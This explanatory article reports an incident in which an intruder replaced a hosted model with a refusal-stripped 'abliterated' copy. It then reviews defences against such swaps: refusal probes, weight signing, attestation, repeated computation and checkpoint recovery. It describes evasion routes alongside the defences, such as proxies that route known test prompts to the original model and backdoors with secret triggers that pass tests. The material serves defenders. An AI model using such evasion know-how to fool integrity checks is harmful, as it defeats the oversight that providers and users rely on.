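In November 2026 an intruder replaced one of the running copies of a model that Prime Intellect was serving to paying customers. Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-3, also rents out access to other developers' models, and this one was V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the intruder made the replacement at 01:24 UTC on 8 November, and the substitute stayed in place for 53 hours, until 06:35 on 10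 November.

The substitute was a publicly downloadable "abliterated" version of the same model, meaning someone had altered its weights so that it would stop refusing requests. The intruder changed nothing else about the service, including the chat template and serving settings.

Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to help customers, were the same as before. The results were very different on three collections of harmful requests:

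| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

Customers who used the model to summarise reports would have noticed nothing and probably suffered no harm, but those who ran public chatbots and relied on the model to refuse requests for help with weapons had lost that protection without knowing it. Prime Intellect keeps no record of requests, which is good for privacy but meant it could not check the answers itself. It contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on refusals to review their own outputs.

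Prime Intellect examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, and every version of a proxy, or relay program, that the intruder had installed. It found no evidence that the intruder had recorded anyone's prompts or reached other models, clusters or keys. It published its notice on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended, while the investigation was still going on. The company did not explain what the intruder wanted, how the intruder got in or how anyone noticed the change. The last two details would be the most useful to other providers.

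### Catching the swap with three prompts

A simple test of refusals could have exposed the substitute within minutes. An operator could send the service three prompts like those in JailbreakBench and raise an alarm if the model answers all of them. The substitute answered 99 of 100 such prompts, while the original answered two. If the answers are independent, the substitute will answer all three prompts with a probability of 0.99³, or about 97%, and the original with a probability of 0.02³, or eight in a million. An operator who ran this test every ten minutes could expect a false alarm about once every 2.4 years.

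Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that answers a borderline request once will probably answer it again. The operator can mostly avoid this by choosing prompts that the original model has refused many times.

Whether the prompts reach the altered copy matters more. A busy service spreads its requests over several copies. If the intruder has replaced one that handles 10% of them, a test prompt gets an answer about 11.7% of the time, and all three test prompts get answers only 0.16% of the time. With 100 prompts, the expected number of answers would rise from two to about 12, which is easier to notice. Testing every running copy directly would be simpler still.

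An intruder who expects tests can evade them, for example with a proxy that recognises prompts from published collections, passes them to the original model, and sends all other requests to the substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists this among the known tricks of dishonest providers, along with using the substitute for only a random share of requests. Most research on such tests deals with companies that charge for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one, but an intruder can use the same tricks.

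*API-TAIL* (2026) describes one of the better tests for partial swaps. The test measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model and looks for a group of unusually unlikely answers. It caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But its false-alarm rate reached 6.9% on some honest services, so an operator who ran it every hour could get more than one false alarm a day. It would probably also do worse against a version like the one in November, which is much closer to the original than the study's substitutes were.

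Hidden instructions that a provider adds to every prompt can also change a model's wording enough to make an honest provider appear to have substituted another model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests which tools a model chooses, which depends less on these instructions. This test might not have helped in November, because the substitute did as well as the original on τ-bench.

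If an intruder can recognise published test prompts, secret ones work better. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who keeps the test material private and looks only at what users can see. The auditor would have to change the prompts regularly, because an intruder with a proxy can record them. Even then, the test can only find changes that somebody thought to look for, so a backdoor with a secret trigger would pass almost any test of this kind.

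### Signatures, attestation and repeated work

Model signing checks that a model's file is the one its publisher signed, whereas behavioural tests examine what the model does. The publisher computes a fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a private key. Before loading the file, a server computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed one. Changing even a single bit makes the two differ.

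This check would have exposed the altered DeepSeek weights if the intruder had been unable to tamper with it. Someone who can replace the model on a server can often edit its startup script too. The operator should therefore run the check on a separate machine, or use attestation if the hardware's report covers the weights. The check must also confirm the right publisher and version, because whoever altered the weights could sign them too.

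Neither method can show that a model's training was sound, because a laboratory that has unknowingly trained a backdoor into its model will still sign the result. Rahaman and colleagues point out that signed runtime modules have a similar weakness.

The best way to check the training itself is to repeat some of the work. Meta runs the same short piece of training on many servers, with settings that should give identical results every time, and looks for servers whose checkpoints differ. Wang's system does this during the real job. Large jobs usually train several copies of a model in parallel on different data. The system occasionally gives several copies the same work and treats any that disagree with the majority as faulty.

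A majority vote protects against hardware faults because they rarely strike many machines at once. But an intruder who controls the orchestrator can install the same malicious module on every machine, so that they all return the same wrong result. The repeat computation therefore has to run on machines and software that the intruder doesn't control. Rahaman and colleagues note that different software gives slightly different results even when nothing is wrong, so the comparison has to allow for small differences.

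Repeating every training step to check for tampering would roughly double the compute needed for training. Repeating a random 1% of the steps would add about 1%. If an intruder alters 200 steps, and repeating an altered step always reveals the change, the 1% check has an 87% chance of catching at least one. An intruder who needs to alter only one step would escape detection 99% of the time.

| Check | November's altered weights | Bits flipped in memory | A backdoor from a malicious module | How an intruder gets around it |
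|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Finds them, if the check is out of the intruder's reach | Misses them, because they flip after loading | Misses it | Switches off the check or steals the signing key |
| Attestation | Finds them, if the report covers the weights | Misses them, though confidential computing keeps other customers off the chip | Helps only if the module isn't on the approved list | Attacks the hardware or gets a bad program approved |
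| Repeated computation | Finds them, if a clean copy answers the same prompts | Finds them, if the second machine is undamaged | Finds it, if the second machine runs clean software | Controls both machines or alters very few steps |
| Behavioural tests | Find them with prompts the original refuses | Find a collapse in accuracy | Miss it unless the tester knows the secret mark | Recognises the tests or alters few answers |

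A company that serves other developers' models should probably start with signed weights and a few refusal prompts, which require few resources. Repeated computation makes more sense for a laboratory that trains its own model, because nobody else can say what the correct weights would have been.

### Choosing a checkpoint after a breach

A served model is fairly easy to restore. Prime Intellect could download DeepSeek's original weights again and compare fingerprints. After an intruder has been in a training cluster, the laboratory can only go back to one of its own checkpoints, and it has to decide which one to trust.

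The newest checkpoint is a poor choice for recovery after an intrusion. Wang points out that wrong numbers carry over from one training step to the next, so an intact file can contain a corrupted model. Restoring a much older checkpoint is safer but discards good work. Repeating only the latest step, as Altenbernd and colleagues do after a hardware fault, won't help against an intruder who may have been there for weeks.

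The owner should first work out the earliest time the intruder could have changed anything. The first alarm usually comes after that, so the owner needs logs from a system the intruder could not edit. The safest checkpoint to restart from is the last one before that time, provided its fingerprint matches a record kept elsewhere. The owner also has to rebuild the machines, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did after July, and reinstall the software from known versions. Otherwise, a poisoned runtime could corrupt the clean checkpoint.

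Suppose an intruder got into a cluster like Lablup's on day 40 of its 55-day run, and the owner found out on day 50. Going back to day 40 would lose ten days of training, but the owner may be able to keep some of the roughly 108 checkpoints saved since then. To check one, the owner loads the previous checkpoint on clean machines, repeats about two hours of training with the same data and compares the results. If every stretch since day 40 matches, the latest checkpoint is as trustworthy as the one from day 40.

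Repeating ten days of training on the same cluster takes another ten days. The owner can save time only by using spare machines to check several stretches of the training run at once, or by checking a sample and accepting some risk. Wang's system avoids much of this delay by checking calculations while the job runs and marking the checkpoints it has verified. After a breach, those marks are useful only if the intruder could neither forge them nor control the machines that did the checking.

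An owner can check for tampering by repeating training and comparing the results, but ordinary training doesn't give exactly the same result twice. Meta had to turn off some features that speed up training before its own comparisons were exact. An owner who leaves such features on has to accept small differences, and a careful intruder could hide changes among them. Even an exact match shows only that the machines followed their instructions. If the intruder altered the training data or code, repeating the training will reproduce the damage. The owner therefore needs to compare the data and code with copies from before the breach, preferably before repeating any training.

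All of this requires old checkpoints, but keeping them conflicts with RAND's advice to keep as few copies of the weights as possible. A reasonable compromise is to keep one checkpoint every few days, encrypted, in storage that the training accounts can add to but not change. The fingerprints should be stored elsewhere so that an intruder who gets into the checkpoint storage can't replace both a checkpoint and its fingerprint.
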